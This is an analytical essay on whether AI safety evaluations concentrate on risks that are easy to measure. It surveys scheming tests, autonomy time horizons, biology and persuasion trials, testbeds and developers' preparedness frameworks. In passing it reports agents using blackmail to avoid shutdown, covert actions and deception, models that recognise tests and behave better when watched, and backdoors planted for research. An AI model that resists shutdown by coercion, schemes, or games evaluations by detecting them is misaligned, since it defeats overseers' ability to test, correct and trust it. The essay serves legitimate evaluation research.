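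The agent can also do much more than pick from a list. It takes many small steps and changes its plan as it sees the results. A single answer doesn't show this process, or whether steps that each look innocent add up to a harmful plan.

Several studies cited by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest that the difference matters in practice. One found that models acting as agents often carry out harmful requests that they usually refuse in a chat. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. In a third, agents from leading developers had harmless assignments, but some used blackmail to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of cases.

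The first two results are good evidence that chat behaviour can be a poor guide to agent behaviour. The blackmail result is less direct evidence, because it doesn't show what the same models would have said in a questionnaire. A direct test would be to ask models what they would do in a situation, put the same models in that situation as agents, and compare their answers with their behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the evidence is preliminary and that the first assumption might be true.

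They argue more convincingly against relying on questionnaires than for the claim that people use them because they are easy. They say practical feasibility is the likely reason, and questionnaires are indeed easier to set up, cheaper to run and easier to mark. But they didn't ask questionnaire designers why they chose that method. Some designers may only want to know whether a model can predict human moral judgements, which a questionnaire is a reasonable way to test. Others were working before agents were common.

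Realistic tests have problems too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees, and an agent may behave better when it recognises a test. Agent tests still come closer to the behaviour in question, but they cost more, so people may well run fewer of them.

If ease affects which methods researchers choose, counting the tests for each concern could hide the streetlight effect. Suppose toxic text and loss of control each had 20 benchmarks, but all 20 for loss of control were questionnaires. Someone comparing only the counts might conclude that ease made no difference, even though nobody had tested what an agent does when it has a chance to escape control.

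To avoid this, a study would have to record what each benchmark tests separately from how it tests it. Li and colleagues propose such a division for agent benchmarks, with ten categories of risk and a six-part description of method. A researcher could then check whether questionnaires make up a larger share of the tests for concerns where realistic tests are expensive or dangerous. If they did, ease of testing would be influencing the choice of method. The researcher could also do a second count that included only tests with good evidence of construct validity. If concerns that are hard to test lost many more tests than those that are easy to test, the original count had made the hard ones look better covered than they were.

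Some questionnaires might remain in that second count. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest trying a test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, to see whether it detects them across many situations and scaffolds. They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be a valid test of a model that people use only for chat. A questionnaire that reliably detected misbehaving models would be worth using because it takes few resources to run, provided that the models were not hiding their behaviour from the test.

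## How building evaluations changes what can be measured

Ease of measurement can be a result of testing as well as a reason for it, because researchers who build one test leave behind tasks, code and scoring rules for the next. Two relations describe the problem:

effort this year = *a* + *b* × (measurability last year) + other influences

measurability this year = starting measurability + *c* × (number of tests so far)

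If *b* is positive, researchers put more effort into concerns that are easier to measure, and if *c* is positive, working on a concern makes it easier to measure. In either case, someone who surveys the field once will find more tests for the concerns that are easier to measure.

Suppose two concerns both start at 2 on a ten-point scale of measurability. A donor pays for ten tests of one because it interests her, and nobody tests the other. If each test adds half a point, the first concern ends at 7 and the second stays at 2. Anyone who surveys the field later will find ten tests for the measurable concern and none for the unmeasurable one. That pattern looks just like the streetlight effect, where researchers study what is easiest to measure, even though the two concerns were equally hard to measure when the donor chose.

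The same thing can happen across a long list of concerns. Suppose starting measurability has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the number of tests has a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to the starting scores. If each test raises measurability by half a point, the tests add variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The correlation between tests and final measurability is then 1.5 / √(1.8² + 1.5²), or 0.64, as high as the one for genes. Here it would come entirely from reverse causation, the same problem that made plasmids doubtful evidence in genetics.

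### Telling cause from effect

Scoring each concern as it stood before the tests existed would solve the problem in the donor example, because both concerns would get a 2. Hindsight makes this harder for real scorers, but documents from the time can help. Karnofsky's December 2022 essay is a good one to use because it gives reasons.

An early measurability score can still reflect tests built before it. The bias benchmark BBQ came out in 2021, so a score for bias at the start of 2023 would already include any effect BBQ had on how easy bias is to measure. Researchers should therefore also count the earlier tests and check whether measurability predicts new tests among concerns that had similar numbers of old ones.

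Another remedy is to use only features that testing can't change. The delay before harm appears is probably the best candidate. Deskilling, for example, might take years to appear, and building more benchmarks won't shorten that delay.

Delay has its own weakness because it could reduce effort for reasons unrelated to measurement. People may care less about harms that are years away. If slow harms turned out to have few tests, impatience could still explain it, even though reverse causation couldn't.

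A third remedy is to compare concerns before and after a change that affects only some of them and is unrelated to how much testing they already had. Suppose a new tool makes one concern easier to test, and the number of new benchmarks for it rises from 3 a year to 9. Over the same period, the number for a similar concern that the tool doesn't help rises from 4 to 6. The tool then seems to account for about four of the six extra benchmarks, since two would probably have come anyway.

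Models that write out their reasoning before answering may have been such a shock. Developers wanted them mainly for their better results on hard problems, but the written reasoning also gave testers a way to look for deceptive plans. It helped much less with measuring the concentration of power. But the same models were also more capable, so deception became a more serious concern just as it became easier to detect. The incidents of 2026 don't separate these two effects either, because they raised alarm and gave testers new material at the same time.

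### Tests of scheming

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what a model's developers or users want. Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in this problem, first reported on an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, in August 2024. Its 14 tasks tested abilities that scheming would require, such as reasoning about oneself and about what other people believe. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model did well at answering questions about other people's beliefs but poorly when it had to act, for instance in a group of tasks where it had to notice that it could succeed only by modifying itself. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

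That December, Apollo reported that several of six leading models would scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal. By September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo had 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). As a proxy for scheming, they measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The covert-action rate of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after training meant to prevent scheming.

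Much more testing followed. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 entries for developers' system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, of which 12 are for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. In one of these, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind built its own tests, described in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, which give a model a chance to pursue its own goals during coding tasks. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests separately whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can scheme when given guidance. It also checks whether they stop when they know about monitoring.

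One would expect this growth if tests make further tests easier, but models also got better at scheming over those two years, which gave developers another reason to test for it. The start of Apollo's work is more informative, because scheming was then hard to test and the available model seemed incapable of doing much harm by it. If a strong version of the streetlight explanation were true, Apollo would have worked on something else.

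### A scale for autonomy

People who worry about AI systems acting without human control need to know how much a system can do on its own. Scores on separate benchmarks are hard to compare, and a test that suits a weak model may be useless for measuring a strong one. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a common scale based on how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the team worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

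They had models and people attempt software tasks, then fitted this curve for each model:

chance of success = σ[*β*(log *h* − log *t*)]

Here *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person, *β* is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*, and *h* is called its time horizon. The horizon was 110 minutes for o3, the strongest model in the study. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, or very roughly 18 to 28 minutes for o3.

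Timing the people took the most work. The team used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours, or about 63 forty-hour weeks. They saved some work by taking 104 of their 170 tasks from two existing collections.

METR found that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete as measured by how long those tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes progress in similar terms. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

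A time horizon measured in human hours depends on which humans were timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a small set of METR's own coding problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Even a perfectly measured horizon would show only a model's capabilities, and someone worried about loss of control also needs to know how the model is inclined to act.

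### Trials with human participants

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a laboratory. Of the 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, half could use leading language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a virus used to carry genes into cells instead of a dangerous one.

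The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions and together spent about 22,600 hours, nine times as many as METR's human attempts took. The trial also required staff, equipment and an independent statistician.

The main measure was completing the three core tasks, which 5.2% of participants with language models did, compared with 6.6% of those without. This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through each task. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

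The trial didn't show that the models were harmless. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence that high scores on biology benchmarks don't translate directly into success for beginners in a laboratory. Models that beat experts on written questions still gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

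Public studies of hands-on laboratory work before this trial were small, short or both, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public. A new model can take a written test within hours, but repeating this trial would mean recruiting another group of beginners for eight weeks.

Persuasion experiments also need people, but only for minutes each instead of weeks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. The persuader was a language model, an ordinary member of the public, a champion debater or a professional canvasser. A comparison group chatted with a model about something non-political.

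The published pay rates allow a rough estimate of the cost. Participants earned about £12 an hour and a typical conversation took 10 to 14 minutes, so their talking time cost around £50,000. Per-conversation bonuses for debaters and the best lay persuaders added about £28,000. The canvassers were paid £140 an hour, which probably came to another £50,000 or more. The full cost was higher, since these sums leave out prizes, preparation and staff.

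Language models changed people's attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap, and the gap disappeared when the researchers made the models write at human speed and length. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model increased donations by 21.3 pence over the comparison group, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

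Most of the effect on attitudes didn't last. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A test that ended with the conversation would have missed this decline, which is important for estimating the harm from AI propaganda.

This work shows how one evaluation can make the next easier. Hackenburg and colleagues took the models' persuasion strategy from earlier experiments that had compared several. They also found that, across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. If that pattern held for new models, testers could roughly estimate persuasiveness by counting claims with software instead of recruiting thousands of people. They would still have to check the estimates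 on real people occasionally, and the method might fail for actions such as voting, since earlier work found that a model's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

People can also give up some control over their own lives by relying on AI, for instance by letting it decide what they believe or what to say to a partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from one week of December 2025.

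The researchers were interested in every form of disempowerment, but privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so before measuring anything they narrowed the concern to a form that was "tractable to investigate". They defined a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or their judgements or actions less true to their own values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a model confirming a user's belief that the government is following them.

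A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe type, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so.

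Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This isn't a very demanding test on a four-level scale, since a judge who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the finding that the problem was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

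Sharma and colleagues published their rating prompts, so any company with its own conversation records could repeat the study, but few outsiders have access to millions of private conversations. For this concern, access to data may matter more than the cost of the test.

The broader worry is that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the work. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI might contribute to this by outcompeting people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. They can't tell from their data whether that is happening.

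### When a test exists but validity is low

These cases show that researchers can build some kind of test for concerns that once seemed impossible to test. We can't tell from them how often such attempts succeed, because failed attempts are much less likely to become well-known papers. In the equations above, each test adds the same amount to measurability, but a test with low construct validity might make a concern look easier to measure when it isn't.

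In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise research on AI scheming by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Those researchers read too many human traits into the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues want scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes. Their criticism, published in July 2025, doesn't cover later tests, but more tests wouldn't answer it if they shared the same weak theory.

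In a post among its *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests measure both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, and that the two are hard to separate. This matters in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and later said it was unsure whether that advice had been right or too cautious.

Other limits on measurement come from the concern itself. A 14-minute conversation can show that a model changes people's minds, but the model's effect on an election also depends on how many voters it reaches, how often, and what the other side is doing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure tends to vary far more than persuasiveness. Researchers can't randomly expose some countries to AI propaganda and keep others free of it, and even a natural comparison would involve only a few elections. Tests of present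 models also can't settle what a future model would do with a real chance to take control, as Karnofsky pointed out.

### Testbeds

When the real case is too dangerous or doesn't exist yet, researchers can use a testbed, a similar problem that is much easier to grade. Aerospace engineers put parts of a rocket in vacuum chambers and shake them on test rigs long before launch. The biology trial was a testbed because participants worked with a harmless virus.

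Testbeds are especially useful for checking whether tools work. For example, one team can secretly train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase, and another team can try to find the hidden behaviour. The first team knows the answer, so scoring is easy. To study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, researchers can use raters who have too little time or expertise and see whether a model learns to fool them. Experts with more time can then check the raters' decisions.

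Results from models with planted problems may not carry over to models that develop problems during training. In TrojAI, a benchmark for detecting hidden behaviour planted in models, some methods did well by searching for simple trigger patterns, because most of the planted triggers happened to be simple. There is no reason to expect the same of a model that developed bad aims during training. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several testbeds that differ in everything except the feature they care about. A tool that works in only one of them probably relies on an incidental feature of that testbed.

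Results from artificial tests can lead people to expect more from training than it delivers closer to real use, as OpenAI's work on scheming shows. Training reduced o3's covert actions about thirtyfold in artificial test environments, but it reduced deception by only a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, on separate conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. OpenAI cautions that the two tests used different methods, so the reductions aren't directly comparable.

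### How tests wear out

Measurability can also fall. Suppose a fifth of the gain from testing fades every year. The concern that went from 2 to 7 would need two new tests a year to stay at 7, and would fall to about 4.6 after three years if everyone stopped working on it. A survey taken then might find many tests for a concern that is once again hard to measure. So reverse causation can exaggerate the link between ease of measurement and effort, while decay can hide it. This is another reason to score concerns as of a fixed date.

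One cause of decay is saturation, when models score so well that a test no longer separates them. In February 2026, Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on its tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, higher than those of the human experts used for comparison. A later model could be much better at sabotage and get almost the same score. METR's time scale postpones this problem by including long tasks, but the longest takes a person about 30 hours, and extending the scale would require people to spend far more time on baselines.

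Fresh test material can also be expensive. To check whether a model can find a software flaw it hasn't read about, testers may want a zero-day, which is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and one tester complained that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Once the flaw becomes public, it is no longer useful for this kind of test.

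A more serious problem is that models increasingly recognise tests, which can change how they behave. When OpenAI researchers edited models' written reasoning to remove the thought that the situation might be a test, covert behaviour increased. It decreased when they added that thought. Training against scheming also made models recognise tests more often, so part of the thirtyfold improvement may have come from that recognition.

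Apollo Research reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had seen. In September, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading, according to the company's blog. Apollo sells such testing, so it has an interest in saying that more is needed, but Bengio and colleagues also found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

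Testers can respond by examining more than the finished model. Another post among Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes that outside evaluators also examine earlier versions, the training tasks and the signals that rewarded the model. This might reveal bad behaviour that the model later learned to hide. But what outside researchers could measure would then depend on how much access the developer grants, which they can't increase by working harder.

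### What evaluators inherit

AI evaluators inherit old datasets, shared software and whatever ways of using a model its developer offers. These all come from other people, so none is quite like a gene's length, which is a natural property.

Evaluators often reuse existing tests and software. In early tests of GPT-4o, Apollo used an existing benchmark called SAD to test what the model knew about itself, and the UK AI Security Institute supplied the questions about other people's beliefs. In November 2024, Apollo adopted Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations, and said it would contribute features. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool Anthropic had already built to study conversations without exposing users' private details.

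Interfaces influence research in less obvious ways. Most persuasion experiments use text, partly because language models are built around it, but people may respond differently to a voice or a face. Interfaces also disappear. OpenAI no longer offered some early versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues used the closest available substitutes. In *SchemeArena*, GPT-4o imitates the software tools that agents call, so the test will still work if the real tools change. This makes the test easier to repeat, but GPT-4o's mistakes could affect the results.

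The release of a shared tool could help show whether researchers put more effort into concerns that are easier to test, since these tools help with some concerns much more than others. Inspect makes it easier to run an agent through hundreds of scheming tests, but it does almost nothing to shorten an eight-week biology trial. If software-only tests grew faster after Inspect's release than tests with human participants, even among concerns that experts had rated equally important beforehand, that would be some evidence that ease of testing attracts effort. A researcher would need to check that the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the release, and that Inspect's makers hadn't built it for concerns whose tests were already growing quickly.

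## Rules, money and incidents as competing explanations

A free tool such as Inspect can increase testing of the concerns it makes easier to study. A company may also run a test because its own policy or a law requires it, because a funder pays for it, or because one of its models has just broken into someone else's computers. These causes are hard to separate from ease of testing, since the people who write policies and provide funding often prefer concerns they already know how to test.

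### Rules that require a concern to be measurable

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for before major releases. OpenAI puts an ability on its main list, the "Tracked Categories", only if the danger meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
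3. The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. People would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy would exist.

OpenAI explicitly made measurability one of the five criteria a danger had to meet to enter its first group. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five. OpenAI put five other abilities in a second group, the "Research Categories": acting alone over long periods, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test), self-replicating and surviving without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI thought some of these needed more research before anyone could measure them rigorously, and it promised to work on better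 tests.

OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving nuclear weapons off the main list, though they are clearly severe enough to be on it. The first is a problem of tractability, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and a company can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The second is that there are physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. These barriers make an AI-assisted attack less likely, so they are partly a reason to consider the danger less important.

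The previous version of the framework listed persuasion, but OpenAI removed it altogether. Measurement was probably not the obstacle, since researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, which include a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. A concern could therefore be measurable and still not meet the criteria. The fifth criterion also works against slow harms such as deskilling, even if researchers can measure them well, unless the harms are irreversible.

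The framework also affects the choice of method. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable" tests, while slower work, such as laboratory studies, happens when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. OpenAI explains this by saying that it now releases models more often. A count of reported tests will therefore be weighted towards the quick ones, even if OpenAI trusts the slow ones more.

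*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI published with the policy, describes the tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations". Evaluations mature through deliberate work, so earlier testing helps a danger qualify for mandatory testing, which then produces more tests.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. That fairly describes the main list, but for GPT-5 OpenAI also had outside groups test long-horizon autonomy, scheming and subversion of oversight, which overlap with the research categories. The policy therefore influenced which tests were mandatory more than which tests were run.

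OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but no new version appears to be public yet. In September it still used the existing version to classify a new model.

The United States government has a vaguer rule. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from the federal standards agency NIST, the centre's national security evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre was first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce described its work in almost the same words under that second name. The latest name probably comes from a presidential order to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA staff were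 hurrying to obey the order in October 2026.

"Demonstrable" could mean that a tester can show the danger today, which is close to measurability, or that the danger is backed by good evidence, which is closer to importance. Cyberattacks fit both meanings, so the government's examples don't settle which one is intended. A danger that only future models would pose fits neither meaning well.

The centre's remit also covers backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour in the systems of foreign adversaries, but it has no matching item for American systems. Hidden behaviour is hard to detect whichever country built the model. If the centre's tests follow this division, the reason would be political priorities rather than measurability.

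Rules that depend on measurability can mislead anyone who compares the two explanations. Suppose a company makes testing mandatory for eight of ten concerns that are easy to measure and two of ten that are hard to measure. Every mandatory concern gets ten tests and every optional one gets two.

The easy concerns then average 8.4 tests and the hard ones 3.6. But easy and hard concerns have ten tests each if they are mandatory and two each if they are optional. A researcher who controls for the rule would therefore find that ease has no effect, even though the company chose which concerns to make mandatory based on ease. To isolate the effect of rules, we need a rule that named a concern before good tests for it existed.

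### Rules that come before the tests

The EU Code of Practice provides such a case, because harmful manipulation is one of its four named risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets the Code and a California law on frontier AI. The Governance Framework's threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident, which is much lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

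The table compares how OpenAI treats each danger in the two documents. Each tier describes a level of ability that OpenAI uses to judge how dangerous a model is.

| Danger | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control, with tiers |
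| Autonomy and evading oversight | Research | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Named, with further research planned |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Named, with no tiers yet |

OpenAI added manipulation to its list about a year after removing persuasion. The two categories overlap heavily, though the newer one concentrates on influence operations and election interference. Legal requirements are the most likely reason for the addition, because OpenAI wrote the document to meet them and still doubted that tests were the right tool. It wrote that its approach was at an early stage and that monitoring after release might suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

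So a rule can quickly put a concern on a company's list without producing a good test. This partly supports both explanations. The Code seems to have changed what OpenAI must consider, and the difficulty of measuring manipulation may explain why so little testing has followed. OpenAI could also think manipulation matters less than the other three risks.

Loss of control shows that writing a test to fit a rule can be awkward. OpenAI's top tier for this risk covers models so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out their attempts to evade human control. If monitoring of a very capable model finds nothing, the model may be safe or in the top tier. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the part on self-improvement.

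Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. DeepMind said the addition built on its research into identifying and evaluating the mechanisms behind manipulation, which suggests that measurability led to inclusion. The EU's Code, published in July, could also have influenced the decision. Both companies had access to published research on manipulation, so it is hard to explain their opposite choices by measurability alone.

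Developers can choose whether to follow the Code, so a better comparison would be between companies that do and companies that don't. If rules drive effort, manipulation testing should grow faster after July 2025 at companies that follow the Code. If measurability drives effort, growth should be similar in both groups, because anyone can use a published test. Companies that sign may already have planned more testing, so the comparison should also account for earlier growth rates.

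### Who runs the tests and who pays

Developers run most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced the evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 were by outsiders. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

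The funding comes largely from a small set of charitable, corporate and government sources. The study found significantly more concentration than would arise if money were spread at random. It could trace only funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

When there are few funders, one funder's decision can greatly change how many tests each concern receives. Suppose a donor pays for half of all outside tests and moves that money from persuasion to sabotage. There would be fewer tests of persuasion and more of sabotage, even though neither had become easier or harder to measure. Such a switch would be a good way to separate the effect of funding from that of measurability, especially if it resulted from new staff or a change in the donor's wealth.

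The concentration of funding doesn't by itself show which concerns funders favour. They may pay for tests that are likely to give clear results, in which case measurability would affect what gets evaluated partly through funding. A researcher could check this by comparing the proposals a funder rejected with those it accepted. If the funder turned down important, well-designed projects because their results would be hard to score, ease of measurement would be affecting its choices.

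Another comparison is between the American and British government institutes. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists called the American centre's funding precarious and put its budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The federation was arguing for a larger American body, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. A danger is about as measurable in Britain as in the United States, so differences in what the two institutes test would have to come mainly from money, remit, staff or access to models. If both tested the same few easily measured dangers despite such different budgets, measurability would look more important.

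Renaming an institution doesn't always change what it works on. NIST's consortium of outside organisations dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, but its six task groups include one on bias and limitations of generative tools and another on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Bias may have remained a subject because tests for it already existed, or because members wanted to continue their work.

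### What developers choose to report

Evaluations of social impacts, such as bias, privacy and environmental damage, provide some of the best evidence against the simple explanation that concerns are evaluated more when they are easier to measure. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources from outside evaluators. The developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining for bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance more widely and more rigorously.

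Developers can test their models for bias at least as easily as outsiders can, because they can use the same public benchmarks and have better access to the models. If ease of testing determined how much testing was done, developers should report at least as much as outsiders do. They may test more than they publish, or think outsiders' published results are enough, but either would be a choice shaped by incentives rather than by the difficulty of measuring bias.

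Environmental impact is an even clearer case because a company can read its electricity use from a meter. Working out one model's share takes more work, but much less than finding out whether a model is scheming. Reporting on environmental impact still fell. Outsiders can't fill this gap because only developers can authoritatively report their costs and infrastructure, the sources of their training data, and how much human labour went into content moderation.

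Developers said in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help product adoption or satisfy a rule. People don't always know or admit their real motives, but this admission is unflattering, so it is more believable than a claim to have chosen purely by importance.

A new customer demand would help test whether commercial pressure explains which concerns get evaluated. If a large buyer began asking for energy figures before signing contracts, and developers published them within months, the demand would be the likely cause, because measurement tools would not have improved in that time. If developers still published nothing useful, secrecy or some practical difficulty would look more important than they had admitted.

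Product pressure may also affect how a company organises its safety staff, although the main recent example is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* repeated the claim that senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biology and cyber. The article also linked the change to preparations for a public share sale and a push to focus on ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) noted in an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Even if the report is right, the reorganisation may not have reduced testing. Finding out would require comparing the number and depth of tests before and after it.

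### How rewarding one task can harm another

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why rewarding people for measurable work may lead them to do less of the work that can't be measured. Their paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considers an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can't measure all the results equally well. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid by test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

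A simplified version shows how this could happen in AI safety. Suppose a researcher spends *t*₁ hours a week building benchmarks, which her manager can count. She spends *t*₂ hours looking for dangers that nobody has described yet, and her manager can't judge how well that is going. She chooses her hours to make this quantity as large as possible:

*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ − ½(*t*₁² + *t*₁*t*₂ + *t*₂²)

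Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are what she gains from an hour of each task, including her interest in the work and any reward for it. The last part is how tiring the work is. Because it includes *t*₁*t*₂, an extra hour on one task makes the other more tiring.

She will add hours to each task until another hour costs as much as it brings her. That gives two equations:

*t*₁ + ½*t*₂ = *w*₁ and *t*₂ + ½*t*₁ = *w*₂

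Now suppose an hour spent looking for new dangers is worth three times as much to the public as an hour spent on benchmarks. The table shows what happens when the manager changes the rewards.

| Situation | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Hours on benchmarks | Hours on new dangers | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Small reward for benchmarks | 21 | 15 | 18 | 6 | 36 |
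| Large reward for benchmarks | 30 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Small reward for both | 21 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 56 |

With a large reward for benchmarks, she works 30 hours instead of 20, but the public benefits less. Her manager sees three times as much benchmark work and may think the reward has succeeded. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can work better than a bonus in cases like this. The result depends on the two tasks competing for her effort, since otherwise rewarding benchmarks would leave the other work unchanged.

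Publication could act like the bonus. A benchmark paper gives reviewers a new dataset, a table of scores and perhaps a ranking of well-known models to check, while months of looking for an unknown danger may produce nothing to submit. A product team could create a similar incentive by praising tests that help it release a model on time.

However, the model is about how well a manager can measure a researcher's output, not how well a researcher can measure a concern. The two are often correlated because a concern that is easy to score gives clear results. But interpretability has produced hundreds of papers despite a reputation for slow progress, and someone can publish an essay on the concentration of power without measuring it.

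Looking at how often researchers repeat old tests on new models would help show whether ease or the prospect of publication has more influence on what they evaluate. Repeating a test is usually easy, but the result may be too routine for a conference. If researchers often repeated tests without hope of publishing, ease would seem to matter in itself. If they rarely did so, and tests became common only when they could lead to a new paper, publication would look like the stronger influence.

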